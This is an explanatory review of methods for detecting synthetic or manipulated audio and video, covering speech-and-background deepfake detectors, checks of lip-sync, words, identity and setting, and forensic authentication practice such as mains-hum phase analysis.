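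Other entries had more trouble with speech. *Component-Level Ensemble Fusion for Speech and Environmental Sound Deepfake Detection* (Runewicz, Schäfer and Steinebach, 2026) describes the fifth-placed system, which had an EER of 21.6% for speech and 12.6% for backgrounds. *Deepfake Audio Detection Using Self-supervised Fusion Representations* (Zaman, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports 33.0% and 18.8%. The baseline system's background EER was 37.7% on validation clips, yet it put nearly all of those clips in the right class, so it could not have been relying on that background score.

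The difficulty seems to depend on the detector. One network that Runewicz and colleagues trained had an EER of 40.8% for speech and 11.8% for backgrounds, while another had 18.2% and 20.5%. Their final system therefore relied almost entirely on one network for speech but gave four networks equal weight for backgrounds.

Original recordings were the easiest to recognise, with an EER of 1.7% even for the baseline. Huang and colleagues trained a separate detector for them and let its output override their main system's, which raised their score from 77.1% to 82.7%. They think this detector picks up small irregularities that mixing leaves in the waveform. If so, it could catch real speech mixed with real crowd noise recorded somewhere else.

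A detector could score well on this dataset by recognising the style of speech, without detecting any mixing. The original recordings come from two collections of everyday sounds, while much of the genuine speech in the mixtures comes from collections of people reading aloud. Testing the detector on original recordings and mixtures that use the same kind of speech would show which cue it relies on.

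### Short edits in both parts

A forger can also change the speech, the background or both for only a moment. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a collection of 126,586 clips to study this in *PC-Mix*. They inserted short sounds into recordings of real places, then laid partly fake speech from PartialSpoof over them. About half of the inserted sounds were real and half were generated, so a detector could not succeed just by identifying insertions.

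After training on such mixtures, their detector could usually identify clips that contained a synthetic passage, with an EER of 7.9% for speech and 3.1% for backgrounds. When it classified each 160-millisecond window separately, the EER rose to 21.8% for speech and 3.9% for backgrounds. A similar detector had a window EER of 11.4% on PartialSpoof's speech without added background. Background sound therefore makes it much harder to find which words are synthetic.

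Real sound from unfamiliar places raised the error rate more than unfamiliar generators did. A detector trained on the backgrounds alone had an equal error rate (EER) of 0.7% in familiar conditions, 1.9% when the inserted sounds came from a new generator, and 9.2% when the surrounding real sound came from a different collection of recordings.

### Eight classes and four paths

An investigator cannot tell from a single "real or synthetic" score whether to doubt the speaker or the setting. Zheng and colleagues therefore built TruMix, a detector that classifies the voice and the background separately and can also report that either is absent. They trained and tested it on MixedTruth, a collection of about 6 million two- or four-second clips.

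They compared TruMix with WavLM, a network pretrained on speech, which they fine-tuned on the same data. This table gives the share of each class that the two systems labelled correctly:

| Voice | Background | Fine-tuned WavLM | TruMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | Real | 53.6% | 78.8% |
| Real | Synthetic | 42.3% | 83.0% |
| Synthetic | Real | 51.3% | 79.0% |
| Synthetic | Synthetic | 46.2% | 83.5% |
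| Real | None | 88.6% | 94.1% |
| Synthetic | None | 88.3% | 93.7% |
| None | Real | 67.9% | 88.8% |
| None | Synthetic | 68.8% | 94.6% |

TruMix starts with a separation program, which estimates how the voice and the background would each sound alone. It divides the recording into small cells of time and frequency and calculates the voice's share of each one. If the estimated voice has a strength of 3 in a cell and the estimated background 1, the voice's share is 75%.

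It then analyses the recording along four paths:

- The speech path examines the frequency content of the estimated voice and gives more weight to moments when the voice is prominent.
- The background path does the same for the estimated background.
- The context path runs WavLM on the original, unseparated sound to capture patterns across the whole clip.
- The artefact path uses a small network to look for fine traces of synthesis in the original sound wave.

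The speech and background paths also receive the frequency content of the original mixture, so evidence that the separator removes is still available. The two paths exchange information, which may help TruMix use mismatches between a voice and its surroundings as evidence.

From these paths, TruMix makes four judgements: whether a voice is present, whether it is synthetic, whether a background is present, and whether that is synthetic. It multiplies the relevant probabilities to score each of the eight classes. Suppose it gives a 95% probability that there is a voice, 10% that the voice is synthetic, 90% that there is a background and 80% that the background is synthetic. The score for a real voice over a synthetic background is

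0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.80 ≈ 0.62

For a real voice with no background, the score is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.10, or about 0.09. The score does not include the probability that the background is synthetic, because that class has no background. This design also helps in training, because every synthetic voice is a training example for the same judgement, whatever sound accompanies it.

Adding the speech and background paths brought most of the improvement over WavLM. The fine-tuned WavLM had an EER of 12.9% on voices but 38.6% on backgrounds, where guessing gives 50%. Adding the two paths lowered these rates to 9.3% and 7.4%, and the complete TruMix reached 7.4% and 7.2%.

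These results may not hold for new generators. Zheng and colleagues did not use any source recording in both the training and test clips, but the same generators may still appear in both. The ESDD2 baseline lost 31 points when its test included newly generated sounds.

TruMix also makes more errors when speech has an echo. In one test, it misclassified 4.7% of manipulated recordings, but 22.4% after the researchers added the echo of a large room to the speech. A forger who wanted to make a speaker seem to be in a cathedral would probably add that echo anyway.

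### Why not separate the sounds first?

A simpler approach would be to separate the voice from the background and run an existing detector on each. Zheng and colleagues tried this with ten detectors of synthetic speech. They counted a recording as fake if either separated sound seemed fake, using the higher of the two scores. They did not retrain the separator or the detectors for the task. This table gives the AUC for the five strongest detectors, two weak ones and TruMix:

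| Detector | Original mixture | After separation |
|---|---|---|
| Nes2Net-X | 90.2% | 76.7% |
| Trident of Poseidon | 89.8% | 78.1% |
| XLS-R+SLS | 88.8% | 85.8% |
| AASIST2 | 87.7% | 79.8% |
| ALDEN | 82.8% | 75.4% |
| RawNet2 | 64.6% | 68.7% |
| TrueEar | 58.0% | 65.6% |
| TruMix | 98.2% | 94.8% |

Separation made all five of the strongest detectors perform worse. Zheng and colleagues give two reasons. A separator can erase or distort the faint traces that a detector needs, because it is designed to recover the audible voice and those traces contribute little to the sound. It also leaves traces of its own. These are absent from ordinary recordings, so a detector trained on such recordings may classify a genuine voice as synthetic after separation.

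A third reason is probably that these detectors learned to judge speech, but half of their input was now background sound. The higher score decided the verdict, so a false alarm on a genuine background was enough to make the whole recording look fake.

The test compared mixtures in which both parts were real with mixtures in which both were synthetic. It did not include mixtures with only one synthetic part, where separation should help most because it could stop the genuine part from hiding the synthetic one.

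PC-Mix provides a second test, which does include them. Zhang and colleagues trained one detector on speech and another on backgrounds, then tried both on mixtures, with and without separation. They also trained new detectors on the mixtures themselves and on separated sounds. These are the EERs for whole clips:

| Training sounds | Test sounds | Speech | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech or background alone | Speech or background alone | 2.2% | 3.6% |
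| Speech or background alone | Mixtures | 29.4% | 44.8% |
| Speech or background alone | Separated from mixtures | 51.4% | 22.9% |
| Mixtures | Mixtures | 8.5% | 3.6% |
| Separated from mixtures | Separated from mixtures | 7.8% | 7.4% |

Without retraining, separation left the speech detector no better than chance but halved the background detector's error rate. Retraining on separated sounds brought both error rates below 8%, so the separator had not removed all the evidence. Most of the harm came from giving the detectors a kind of sound they had not trained on. Compared with training directly on the mixtures, separation offered little advantage and doubled the error rate for backgrounds.

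Separation can also work as part of a larger system. *CompSpoof* trained the separator and detectors together, which encourages the separator to preserve traces of synthesis. The jointly trained system outperformed the paper's baseline. TruMix keeps its separator fixed but uses the output as a guide alongside the original sound.

### Finding a synthetic sound or an unsuitable one

TruMix would not detect a real speech mixed with real crowd noise from another event, since both recordings are genuine. Zheng and colleagues explicitly exclude such combinations from TruMix's task. In a video, the picture may expose the mix, for example by showing the speaker alone in an office.

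In *MADBench*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested detection of synthetic sound and of sound that does not suit the scene. They used four versions of each of 1,378 real YouTube clips, all with the original pictures: one with the real sound, one with synthetic speech, one with synthetic background sound and one with both speech and background synthetic. Only some of the synthetic backgrounds suit the visible scene.

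A detector does not need the picture to find synthetic sound. The researchers fitted simple classifiers to the outputs of three networks pretrained on sound and video, and all three did better with sound alone than with sound and picture. The best, CAV-MAE Sync, had an AUC of 97.5% with sound alone and 95.4% with both. The pictures were the same in the real and fake versions, so they could not help tell the two apart.

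Synthetic backgrounds were easier for these networks to detect than synthetic speech, unlike in some of the ESDD2 results. Given sound and picture, CAV-MAE Sync had an AUC of 96.3% for backgrounds and 84.9% for speech. Even WavLM, which had done poorly on MixedTruth's backgrounds, reached 85.8% on these backgrounds. A synthetic background could also help hide a cloned voice. For two of the three networks, the AUC for synthetic speech fell by nearly 14 points when the background was synthetic too.

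Part of this success may come from how the researchers built the clips. They used a separator to estimate the speech and treated everything left over as the background. Adding the two together roughly restores the original sound, because the separator's errors cancel out. Replacing one part leaves the errors in the other, and a detector could respond to those errors instead of to traces of synthesis.

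Judging whether a sound suits the scene does require the picture, since the same traffic noise fits a street but not a library. Li and colleagues trained classifiers to make this judgement, then tested them with the correct video and with a video from another clip. If a classifier was really comparing sound with picture, the wrong video should have lowered its score. The table gives AUCs for real backgrounds, where the unsuitable ones came from a different type of scene, and for synthetic backgrounds:

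| Network | Real backgrounds: correct video | Real backgrounds: wrong video | Synthetic backgrounds: correct video | Synthetic backgrounds: wrong video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageBind | 74.4% | 71.9% | 55.1% | 53.1% |
| PE-AV | 72.6% | 73.1% | 53.2% | 54.4% |
| CAV-MAE Sync | 80.8% | 79.5% | 52.3% | 50.7% |

The wrong video made little difference, so the classifiers relied mostly on the sound. With real backgrounds, they may have detected that the speech and the background came from different recordings. That clue didn't help when both the suitable and the unsuitable backgrounds were synthetic, and the performance of all three networks fell close to chance. Four general multimodal models, tested without extra training, performed near chance with both real and synthetic backgrounds.

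## Checking whether sound and picture agree

A consistency check tests whether two channels fit each other, rather than whether each seems genuine. Suppose a video shows a finance minister giving a speech. Her lips should move when the sounds occur and form the words that viewers hear. The voice should be hers, and the echo and background noise should suit the room. These four relations (timing, words, identity and setting) take different methods to check, and a forger can get some right and others wrong.

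### Timing

Chung and Zisserman's *Out of time* presents SyncNet, a program that measures how far a video's sound runs ahead of or behind the lips. One neural network turns five frames of the mouth, or 0.2 seconds of video, into a list of 256 numbers, and another does the same for 0.2 seconds of sound. The researchers trained both networks on about 600 hours of BBC television. Training brought the two lists closer together for genuine pairs and pushed them apart for false pairs until they were at least a set distance apart. The researchers made the false pairs by shifting a clip's own sound by up to two seconds, so the networks could not succeed by learning which voice belongs to which face.

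SyncNet checks a video by comparing each piece of picture with all the sound within a second of it. For each possible delay, it averages the distances between picture and sound over the clip, then picks the delay with the smallest average. In 81% of tests on a single 0.2-second piece, the chosen delay was close enough to the true one that a viewer would notice no error. Averaging over a clip raised this to more than 99%.

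SyncNet also gives a confidence score, the median distance minus the smallest one, which can distinguish a late sound track from one that belongs to other footage. If the sound is only late, one delay fits much better than the rest, and the score is about 6 or 7 in Chung and Zisserman's examples. If the sound is unrelated to the lip movements, no delay fits well and the score is close to zero.

A forger can defeat this check by generating lip movements from the sound that will accompany them. *A Lip Sync Expert Is All You Need* (2020) introduced Wav2Lip, which does this. Its creators first trained a network like SyncNet on real video and then froze it, according to sync.so's *A lip sync expert is all you need*. They then trained Wav2Lip to produce lip movements that the frozen network scored as synchronised with the sound.

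In *SpeechForensics*, Liang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tried to catch such fakes by using longer stretches of speech. They use AV-HuBERT, a network trained on real videos to predict hidden stretches of speech from what surrounds them. They give it the lips alone and then the sound alone, and each time it produces a list of numbers for every frame. The matching score is the average cosine similarity between the lip lists and the sound lists. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated. The program tries different delays between sound and picture, keeps the best score, and flags the video if that score is low.

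For comparison, the researchers built a version that considers only five frames at a time. These are the AUCs on fakes from FakeAVCeleb and KoDF, a Korean collection:

| Fakes | Five frames at a time | Longer stretches |
|---|---|---|
| Face swaps by Faceswap | 69.3% | 93.9% |
| Face swaps by FSGAN | 85.4% | 96.0% |
| Lips redrawn by Wav2Lip | 0.1% | 100% |
| KoDF | 48.3% | 91.7% |

The five-frame version almost always scored the Wav2Lip fakes as better matched to their sound than the genuine clips. The two versions also use different networks, so the window length may not explain the whole difference. But in another test, the long version kept improving as clips grew to 16 seconds, which suggests that longer patterns help.

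This advantage may not last. A forger could presumably train a generator against AV-HuBERT, just as Wav2Lip's creators did with their frozen network. SpeechForensics was already no better than guessing on some BabelFake clips that paired redrawn lips with the speaker's original voice. Liang and colleagues also left out FakeAVCeleb's voice-only fakes, so their results do not cover a cloned voice over real footage.

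### Words

People have to close their lips to say M, B or P. Agarwal, Farid and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Deep-Fake Videos from Phoneme-Viseme Mismatches*, used this fact to look for fakes. They transcribed each sound track with Google's speech recogniser, corrected the transcript by hand, and located the start of every M, B and P. An analyst then checked whether the lips closed in any of six frames around each start. The researchers also shifted the whole sound track by up to a second to find the best overall agreement, so that an ordinary delay would not count against a video.

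In genuine videos, the lips closed for 99.7% of 1,582 such sounds. In three sets of laboratory fakes, they closed for 76.8%, 70.2% and 18.7%. In four deepfakes from Instagram and YouTube, the figure was 45.5% at first but rose to 90.9% once the researchers corrected the delay between sound and picture, so most of the apparent mismatches came from poor timing.

Fakes are easier to detect in longer clips because there is more time for a mismatch to occur. The four online fakes had about one mismatch every 20 seconds, so a ten-second excerpt might easily contain none. With 30 seconds of video, the manual method identified nearly all the laboratory fakes and wrongly flagged 4% of the originals.

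Comparing whole transcripts uses many more sounds. In *Lost in Translation*, Bohacek and Farid (2024) transcribed the audio with speech recognition and the lip movements with automated lip-reading. They found that the two transcripts differed significantly more in lip-sync deepfakes than in authentic videos.

In *DiMoDif*, Koutlis and Papadopoulos (2024) tested a simple version of this idea. They counted the changes needed to turn one transcript into the other and divided by their combined length. If the lip-read transcript is "I will sign" and the audio transcript is "I will not sign", the difference is four characters, counting a space, out of 26, or 15%. In a one-minute speech of about 900 characters, the same four characters would make a difference of only 0.2%, which lip-reading errors would easily hide.

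The transcript difference had an AUC of 93.3% on FakeAVCeleb, where the fakes are manipulated throughout, but 77.8% on LAV-DF and 62.8% on AV-Deepfake1M, where the edits are short.

Koutlis and Papadopoulos's full detector, DiMoDif, compares the internal features of a lip-reading network and a speech recogniser frame by frame. They keep the two networks separate because a joint one would use each stream to fill gaps in the other, which would hide the disagreement. DiMoDif reached AUCs of 99.7%, 99.8% and 96.3% on the same three collections. It did much worse on unfamiliar material, scoring 54.0% on AV-Deepfake1M after training on FakeAVCeleb.

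*Self-Supervised Video Forensics by Audio-Visual Anomaly Detection* (2023) points out that face swaps preserve the synchronisation between sound and picture, which makes them a useful test of these methods. DiMoDif still ranked every face swap in FakeAVCeleb above the dataset's genuine clips, even when it had not been trained on that kind of swap. Koutlis and Papadopoulos explain that swapping often makes the mouth move unnaturally, so the lip-reader makes mistakes that the speech recogniser does not.

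However, DiMoDif's AUC on cloned voices over real video was 51.6% when it had not trained on any clips of that kind. Comparing the spoken words with those read from the lips can catch a fake voice only if the words differ, and the clones in FakeAVCeleb probably repeat the original words.

Different words can look the same on the lips. M and B need the same mouth shape, so a forger who replaced "million" with "billion" could leave the lips in the video unchanged. Lips redrawn to match a false sound track may also form the words well enough to pass the check.

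Researchers disagree about how well such checks carry over to new languages. SpeechForensics, which learned mostly from English, had AUCs of at least 97.2% on every language group in one collection. Chen and Xu (2026) say in *BioLip* that detectors based on agreement between sound and lips fail when the language or generator changes. Their own detector is a single-channel check of the picture for jittery lip movements that human muscles would not produce.

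### Identity

A voice can match the lips and still belong to someone else. POI-Forensics, a 2023 detector named for the "person of interest", compares a questioned video with known footage. Its designers trained it on real videos of many people to place clips of the same person close together and clips of different people far apart. To check a video of a president, an examiner collects genuine recordings of that president. The program then measures how far the face movements and the voice in the questioned video are from the nearest genuine examples. A large distance in either suggests manipulation.

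In *Watch Those Words*, Agarwal, Hu and colleagues (2021) identify a person by how their face moves when they say particular things. A politician might habitually raise her eyebrows on "never", for example. A lookalike would probably lack that habit, and in old footage dubbed with a new voice, the eyebrows would rise at the wrong words. The method is meant to catch these simple tricks as well as AI deepfakes.

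An identity check needs reference footage, which usually exists for presidents but not for people like Ahmed, the migrant in Tunis whose words someone replaced. It also cannot expose a fake made by combining one person's own recordings, such as the spliced Obama speech. Illness and age can cause false alarms because they change a voice. The real recording of Trump explaining that he was hoarse from shouting might well sound unlike his other speeches.

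### Setting

ImageBind is a network that turns sounds and pictures into lists of 1,024 numbers in a shared space, so that a picture of a dog and the sound of barking should end up close together. Deshmukh, Hambarde and colleagues (2026), in *Are DeepFakes Realistic Enough?*, used it to score how well a sound track suits a video. They averaged the lists for the video's frames into a single list *v*, took the list *a* for the sound, and calculated

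*s* = ½ (*a* · *v* / (|*a*| |*v*|) + 1)

The fraction is the cosine similarity, which runs from −1 to 1, and the rest of the formula rescales it to run from 0 to 1. For example, the two-number lists *a* = (3, 4) and *v* = (4, 3) have a cosine of 24/25, or 0.96, and a score of 0.98. If *v* were (4, −3), the cosine would be 0 and the score 0.5.

A forger can defeat this score by choosing sound from the same kind of place. For example, applause from one conference hall would fit video of another, because the score does not identify the particular hall. Averaging the frames also discards the order of events, so hearing a door slam before seeing it close would not lower the score. ImageBind may also respond only weakly to the picture, since replacing the video with an unrelated one barely affected the ImageBind classifier in MADBench.

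A program can also check whether the face and the voice express compatible moods. *EMO-BOOST* (Marik, Klemt and Rohrbach, 2026) combines an ordinary detector with one that follows the emotions in both. Adding the emotion detector raised the average AUC on unfamiliar kinds of fake in FakeAVCeleb by 2.1%. This gain is small, and some of it may come from spotting implausible emotions within the sound or the picture alone, because the emotion detector looks for those as well.

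### Innocent disagreement

Sound and picture often disagree in genuine recordings. According to Chung and Zisserman, television sound can be out of step with the lips by several hundred milliseconds, and viewers notice when it is more than about 125 milliseconds late or 45 milliseconds early. In film production, a 45-millisecond gap can justify checking an entire film by hand (Fernandez-Labrador, Akçay and colleagues, *DiVAS*, 2024). A constant delay is easy to correct, and SyncNet and SpeechForensics both search for one.

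Dubbing is harder to allow for because the delay keeps changing. *A Deep Dive Into Neural Synchrony Evaluation for Audio-visual Translation* (Nayak, Schuler and colleagues, 2022) notes that dubbed video has a lot of this local jitter, whereas SyncNet's designers meant it for constant shifts. A program could let the delay vary during the clip, but that makes fakes match better too. When Liang and colleagues tried it, their AUC on FaceForensics++ fell from 97.6% to 93.7%. A dubbed film would also fail a word check and an identity check, even though nobody intended to deceive.

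The speaker is often off screen. For the *AVID* collection, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) sorted segments of YouTube videos by whether there was speech and whether a speaker was visible. They found that 42% had a visible speaker, 23% had speech from someone off screen, such as a narrator, and 35% had no speech. A lip check should therefore be able to return "not applicable". Otherwise it may treat a documentary narrator the same way as a cloned voice laid over old footage.

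### Real sound with real pictures from elsewhere

Deshmukh and colleagues tested whether detectors notice a false pairing when neither stream is synthetic. They took real speech and real pictures from VoxCeleb2, a collection of YouTube clips of celebrities talking, and made 5,996 mismatched pairs. In one version, both streams come from the same person on different occasions, in another from two people of the same gender, and in a third from a man and a woman. They added these pairs to FakeAVCeleb's four groups as a fifth.

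They tested three detectors. FGMDF treats pieces of sound and picture as points in a network and analyses the links between them. FGI measures the distance between sound features and picture features. AVDF feeds AV-HuBERT's output for both streams into a classifier. This table shows their accuracy on the original four groups, with mismatched pairs added to the test, and after retraining on all five groups, using pairs from the same person. The last two columns give F1 scores after retraining.

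| Detector | Four groups | Pairs added | After retraining | F1, genuine recordings | F1, mismatched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGMDF | 99.5% | 80.1% | 98.8% | 84.9% | 98.3% |
| FGI | 95.2% | 71.6% | 91.2% | 22.5% | 87.5% |
| AVDF | 87.0% | 68.5% | 67.7% | 52.0% | 57.0% |

Most of FGMDF's fall from 99.5% to 80.1% comes from having no correct label for mismatched pairs. Before retraining, the detectors could give only the four original labels, so every answer about such a pair counted as wrong. If these pairs made up 19.5% of the test, they alone would cause the whole fall. FGMDF's F1 scores for the three groups of fakes changed by about a point or less, which fits this explanation. It seems to have labelled nearly all the mismatched pairs "both real", which is true of each stream taken separately.

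FGI and AVDF apparently labelled some of the pairs "only the picture fake", since their F1 scores for that group fell by 22 and 15 points. These answers also count as mistakes in the study, but in practice they would be more useful than FGMDF's because they would at least make an editor look again.

Retraining helped FGMDF and FGI but not AVDF. The benefit for FGI is doubtful, though, because its F1 for genuine recordings fell from 70.2% in the original four-group test to 22.5%. A detector that so often confuses genuine recordings with mismatched ones would be hard to use.

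The researchers then gave FGMDF and AVDF the ImageBind score as an extra input. AVDF's accuracy rose to about 73% on all three versions of the pairs. FGMDF's accuracy fell by half a point on same-person pairs, changed little on same-gender pairs, and rose from 93.6% to 98.9% on pairs of a man and a woman. Each result comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

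Training on mismatched pairs may also help detect ordinary fakes. On LAV-DF, FGMDF's reported accuracy rose from 72.1% to 92.8% with five-group training. Adding the ImageBind setting score raised it by only another 0.02 points, so the gain did not come from that score.

### Would the lips have given the pairs away?

Deshmukh and colleagues' claim that their pairs have no synchronisation errors is hard to believe. VoxCeleb2 consists mainly of close-ups of people talking, and speech from one event will not match the lips of someone saying different words at another. Cutting the sound to the length of the video does not fix this. SyncNet should find no delay at which such a pair fits, just as it found none for Chung and Zisserman's example of unrelated sound and picture.

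The researchers attribute AVDF's failure to its reliance on lip synchronisation. But SpeechForensics uses the same underlying network, AV-HuBERT, and it separated most kinds of fake from real clips without training on any fakes. SpeechForensics compares the lips and the sound directly, whereas AVDF joins the two sets of features and relies on a classifier to find the relation between them. AVDF's failure may therefore come from how it uses the features. Running SpeechForensics or SyncNet on the 5,996 pairs would show whether it does, and I expect either would catch most of them.

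The retrained detectors could also have identified the pairs without comparing sound and picture. When the speech was shorter than the video, the researchers repeated part of the speech or changed its speed. Repetition leaves an exact copy of earlier sound, which natural speech never contains. They also standardized the loudness, picture size and frame rate of the new group's clips. If FakeAVCeleb's clips did not go through the same steps, loudness alone might have been enough to identify the new group. The new pairs could come from any of about 6,000 speakers, while FakeAVCeleb has 500, so unfamiliar faces might be another clue.

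FGMDF's results make such clues seem more likely. It did best on pairs from the same person, with 98.8%, and worst on pairs of a man and a woman, with 93.6%. It seems to have mistaken many of the mixed pairs for fakes with a cloned voice. A detector that judged whether the voice suited the face would probably have shown the opposite order, because a man's voice on a woman's face should be the easiest mismatch to notice.

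A cleaner test would use each sound track and each picture in both a true pair and a false one. With two clips of equal length, the true pairs would keep each clip's own sound, and the false pairs would swap the sounds. Neither the sound nor the picture alone could then show whether a pair was true, for the same reason as in the day-and-night example. The researchers should also separate and rejoin the true pairs, so that they carry the same traces of processing as the false ones. As a control, they could train one classifier on the sound alone and another on the pictures alone, and check that neither does better than guessing.

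Testing setting separately from lip movements would also require clips that hide the mouth, such as footage of a crowd or of a speaker filmed from behind. A detector that still found the false pairs would have to be using something other than lip movements.

### Longer videos with several kinds of mismatch

AVID covers more kinds of mismatch than those between lips and speech. It has 11,200 videos averaging almost four minutes, and three-quarters of them contain mismatched segments. A language model chose a suitable mismatch for each segment from eight types, and people reviewed its choices. Software then left the pictures unchanged and shifted the sound by 0.5 to 3 seconds, replaced the speech with a cloned voice saying something contradictory, raised or lowered the voice's pitch, faded the volume, or changed the background sound or music.

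This method has a weakness similar to that of the semantic mismatch study, because every mismatched segment has altered sound. Delayed sound begins with silence, contradictory speech is synthetic, and a pitch-shifted voice may sound artificial. Chen and colleagues criticise earlier deepfake collections because models can succeed on them by finding flaws in one stream, but their own collection may have the same problem.

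AVID was hard for general multimodal models, however. On short clips, half of which were mismatched, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 69.7% of the time. Qwen3-Omni scored 52.6%, and training on AVID raised this only to 61.3%, so it evidently did not learn an easy shortcut. On whole videos, Gemini scored 84.9%, but answering "mismatched" every time would score 75%. When Gemini detected a mismatch in a whole video, the times it gave matched the actual times poorly, with an average intersection over union of 26.2%.

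A second stream can even worsen such models' results. In *AVI-Bench* (2026), removing either the sound or the pictures improved most models' results on a group of tasks that they could complete with one stream.

### Evidence outside the recording

If a forger pairs real footage with suitable real sound and no speaker is visible, the recording may contain no sign of the falsehood. A fact-checker then has to find the original. The detector in *From Manipulation to Mistrust* (2026) looks for disagreements within a short video and then retrieves outside evidence about its claims, but it still has trouble with specialised or fast-changing subjects.

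In *When Seeing Is Not Believing*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI models can find and use original videos. They collected 222 manipulated videos, including face swaps, reordered events and real footage placed in a false context. They kept only those in which GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had failed to notice the manipulation by looking. Nine models then searched the web for related videos, compared them with the manipulated one, and described what was false. Each video had three to five false points to find.

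GPT-5.5 did best, finding 61.4% of the points overall and every point in 43.2% of the videos. It found 88.5% of the points when real footage had been spliced into a false context, but only 11.1% in face swaps. Yu and colleagues report that models often mistook synthetic content for ordinary splicing. All 222 videos were manipulated, so the test gives no false-alarm rate. The models also compared only sampled frames, so a video with a cloned voice could match its original in every sampled frame even if the speaker never said those words.

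## How forensic examiners authenticate a recording

Fact-checkers usually work from a copy they found online. A forensic examiner preparing evidence for a court can often obtain the recorder, the first file it produced and a statement from the person who made the recording. The examiner can therefore check whether the recording fits the account of how it was made. The Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence (SWGDE), which writes guidance for forensic laboratories, defines the task this way, and its *Best Practices for Digital Audio Authentication* (version 1.3, September 2018) sets out the method.

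Examiners test whether a recording is what it is submitted as, which is a separate question from whether it contains synthetic material. A trimmed radio interview contains none, but it fails the test if someone submits it as a continuous recording. If a caller speaks through a voice clone and the recipient records the call, the file can pass because it is an original, unedited recording, even though the voice is synthetic.

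Examiners were authenticating recordings long before voice cloning. On a White House tape of 20 June 1972, a buzz covers 18½ minutes of a conversation between President Richard Nixon and his chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, while the rest of the tape is intact. Six experts appointed by the court reported in 1974 that someone had erased the passage in at least five separate operations, working the recorder's keys by hand. They relied partly on the marks that a recorder's magnetic heads leave on tape when they start and stop. DSU Digital Sound Design's *Forensic Audio Analysis* describes how examiners make such marks visible to find overlapping erasures. The panel could show that someone had altered the tape, but could not determine what Nixon and Haldeman had said.

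### Custody and test recordings

SWGDE tells examiners to ask for the original file and find out who has held it since it was recorded. They should also ask when and where the recording was made, who was present, and which recorder, microphone and power source were used. They then make test recordings, called exemplars, on the same recorder or another of the same model.

A sample case in the guidance shows why exemplars matter. One person says a recording of a conversation is continuous, and the other person in the conversation says someone paused the recorder. The file lasts about 4.5 seconds, and its header names an Olympus WS-321M voice recorder. Its time stamps indicate a 36-second session, including 32 seconds of pause.

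The examiners made several recordings on another Olympus WS-321M recorder, some continuous and one with a pause. They also used Adobe Audition, an audio editor, to cut a section from a copy of the disputed file. In the edited copy's header, Audition's name had replaced the Olympus entries. The disputed file still had those entries, and a break at about 2.7 seconds resembled the pause in the test recording. The examiners concluded that the file was consistent with an unedited original that someone had paused while recording. Most of the conversation was missing from it.

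### Tests of the whole file

SWGDE divides tests into global tests of the whole file and local tests of a particular passage. The first global tests examine the file's structure. A media file is a container that holds the sound or pictures in blocks, along with the information needed to play them. Different cameras and programs arrange these blocks differently. *Authentication and integrity of smartphone videos through multimedia container structure analysis* (2024) describes a comparison of 19 digital camera models, 14 phone models and six editing programs, which found that manufacturers do not follow the container standards strictly. Those deviations help examiners identify the device or program that last saved a file. *An Overview of Recent Work in Media Forensics* (2022) covers automated methods that compare the structure of MP4 files for the same purpose.

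A careful forger can rewrite a file's header to match the claimed recorder. If a file supposedly came straight from the recorder, an editing program's name in it is therefore stronger evidence against that claim than a matching header is for it.

Compression history can reveal that someone saved a file again. Roughly speaking, compression programs save space by converting each short stretch of sound into a set of frequency strengths and rounding each strength to a multiple of some step, which discards detail. Suppose a recorder uses a step of 5 and an editing program later saves the sound with a step of 3. The first rounding leaves values such as 0, 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30, and the second turns these into 0, 6, 9, 15, 21, 24 and 30. A file compressed only once, with a step of 3, would also contain 3, 12, 18 and 27, so the missing values point to an earlier compression. Real programs vary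 the step, and examiners look for statistical traces of such gaps.

A second compression can be innocent, since someone may have shrunk the file only to email it. It matters when the person submitting the file says it is the original. It can also help examiners locate an edit if one passage has a different compression history from the rest.

Another global test measures DC offset, a slight shift of the whole waveform above or below zero that comes from the recorder's electronics. Examiners compare the offset with exemplars and check whether it changes during the recording. SWGDE warns that a different microphone, setting or location can also change the offset.

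### Mains hum

Power grids supply alternating current at about 50 cycles a second (50 Hz) in Europe and 60 in North America. The frequency drifts slightly as operators balance supply and demand, and the drift is the same across a whole grid, as DSU Digital Sound Design's *ENF Analysis and Metadata Consistency* explains. Recorders that are plugged in or close to power cables can pick up this signal, which examiners call the electric network frequency (ENF), as a faint hum.

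An examiner can check a recording's claimed date and time by comparing the drift in the recording with a database of past grid measurements. *1D-CNN-based audio tampering detection using ENF signals* credits this method to the Romanian researcher Grigoras. A short clip may contain too little drift for a reliable match.

The hum can also reveal a cut without any database. At exactly 50 Hz, each cycle lasts 20 milliseconds. Suppose someone removes 1.005 seconds from a recording. That is 50 whole cycles and a quarter of another, so the hum suddenly skips a quarter of a cycle at the cut. Examiners call this a phase jump of 90 degrees. The general formula, ignoring whole turns of 360 degrees, is

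phase jump = 360° × *f* × *d*

where *f* is the frequency of the hum and *d* is the length of the removed passage in seconds.

Removing exactly one second from a recording with a 50 Hz mains hum would take out 50 whole cycles and leave no jump in the hum's phase. If a forger cuts without regard to the hum, and an examiner can detect only jumps of more than 20 degrees in either direction, about 11% of cuts (40/360) will go unnoticed. A forger who knows about the test can choose the length of the cut to suit the hum, but this is harder for long cuts because the hum's frequency drifts. At 49.98 Hz, one minute contains 2,998.8 cycles, so a cut of exactly one minute would cause a jump of 72 degrees.

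Many recordings have no usable hum, and SWGDE's sample file had none. The test also misses sounds laid over a recording without cutting it. For example, adding a booing crowd to a speech leaves the hum unbroken.

### Tests of one passage

Local tests start with listening. SWGDE advises examiners to play the recording repeatedly, concentrating in turn on the voices, the background and any unusual noises. They then inspect suspicious moments on screen. The waveform shows sudden changes in the signal, a plot of power can show inserted silence, and a spectrogram, which plots frequency against time, can show a background sound stopping abruptly.

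Joining two pieces of sound without blending them can leave a jump between neighbouring samples. If the waveform runs 0.20, 0.21, 0.22 and then −0.35, the last step is 57 times as large as each earlier step. Crossfades like those in LlamaPartialSpoof would smooth out most such jumps. The automated splice detectors described earlier look for subtler signs.

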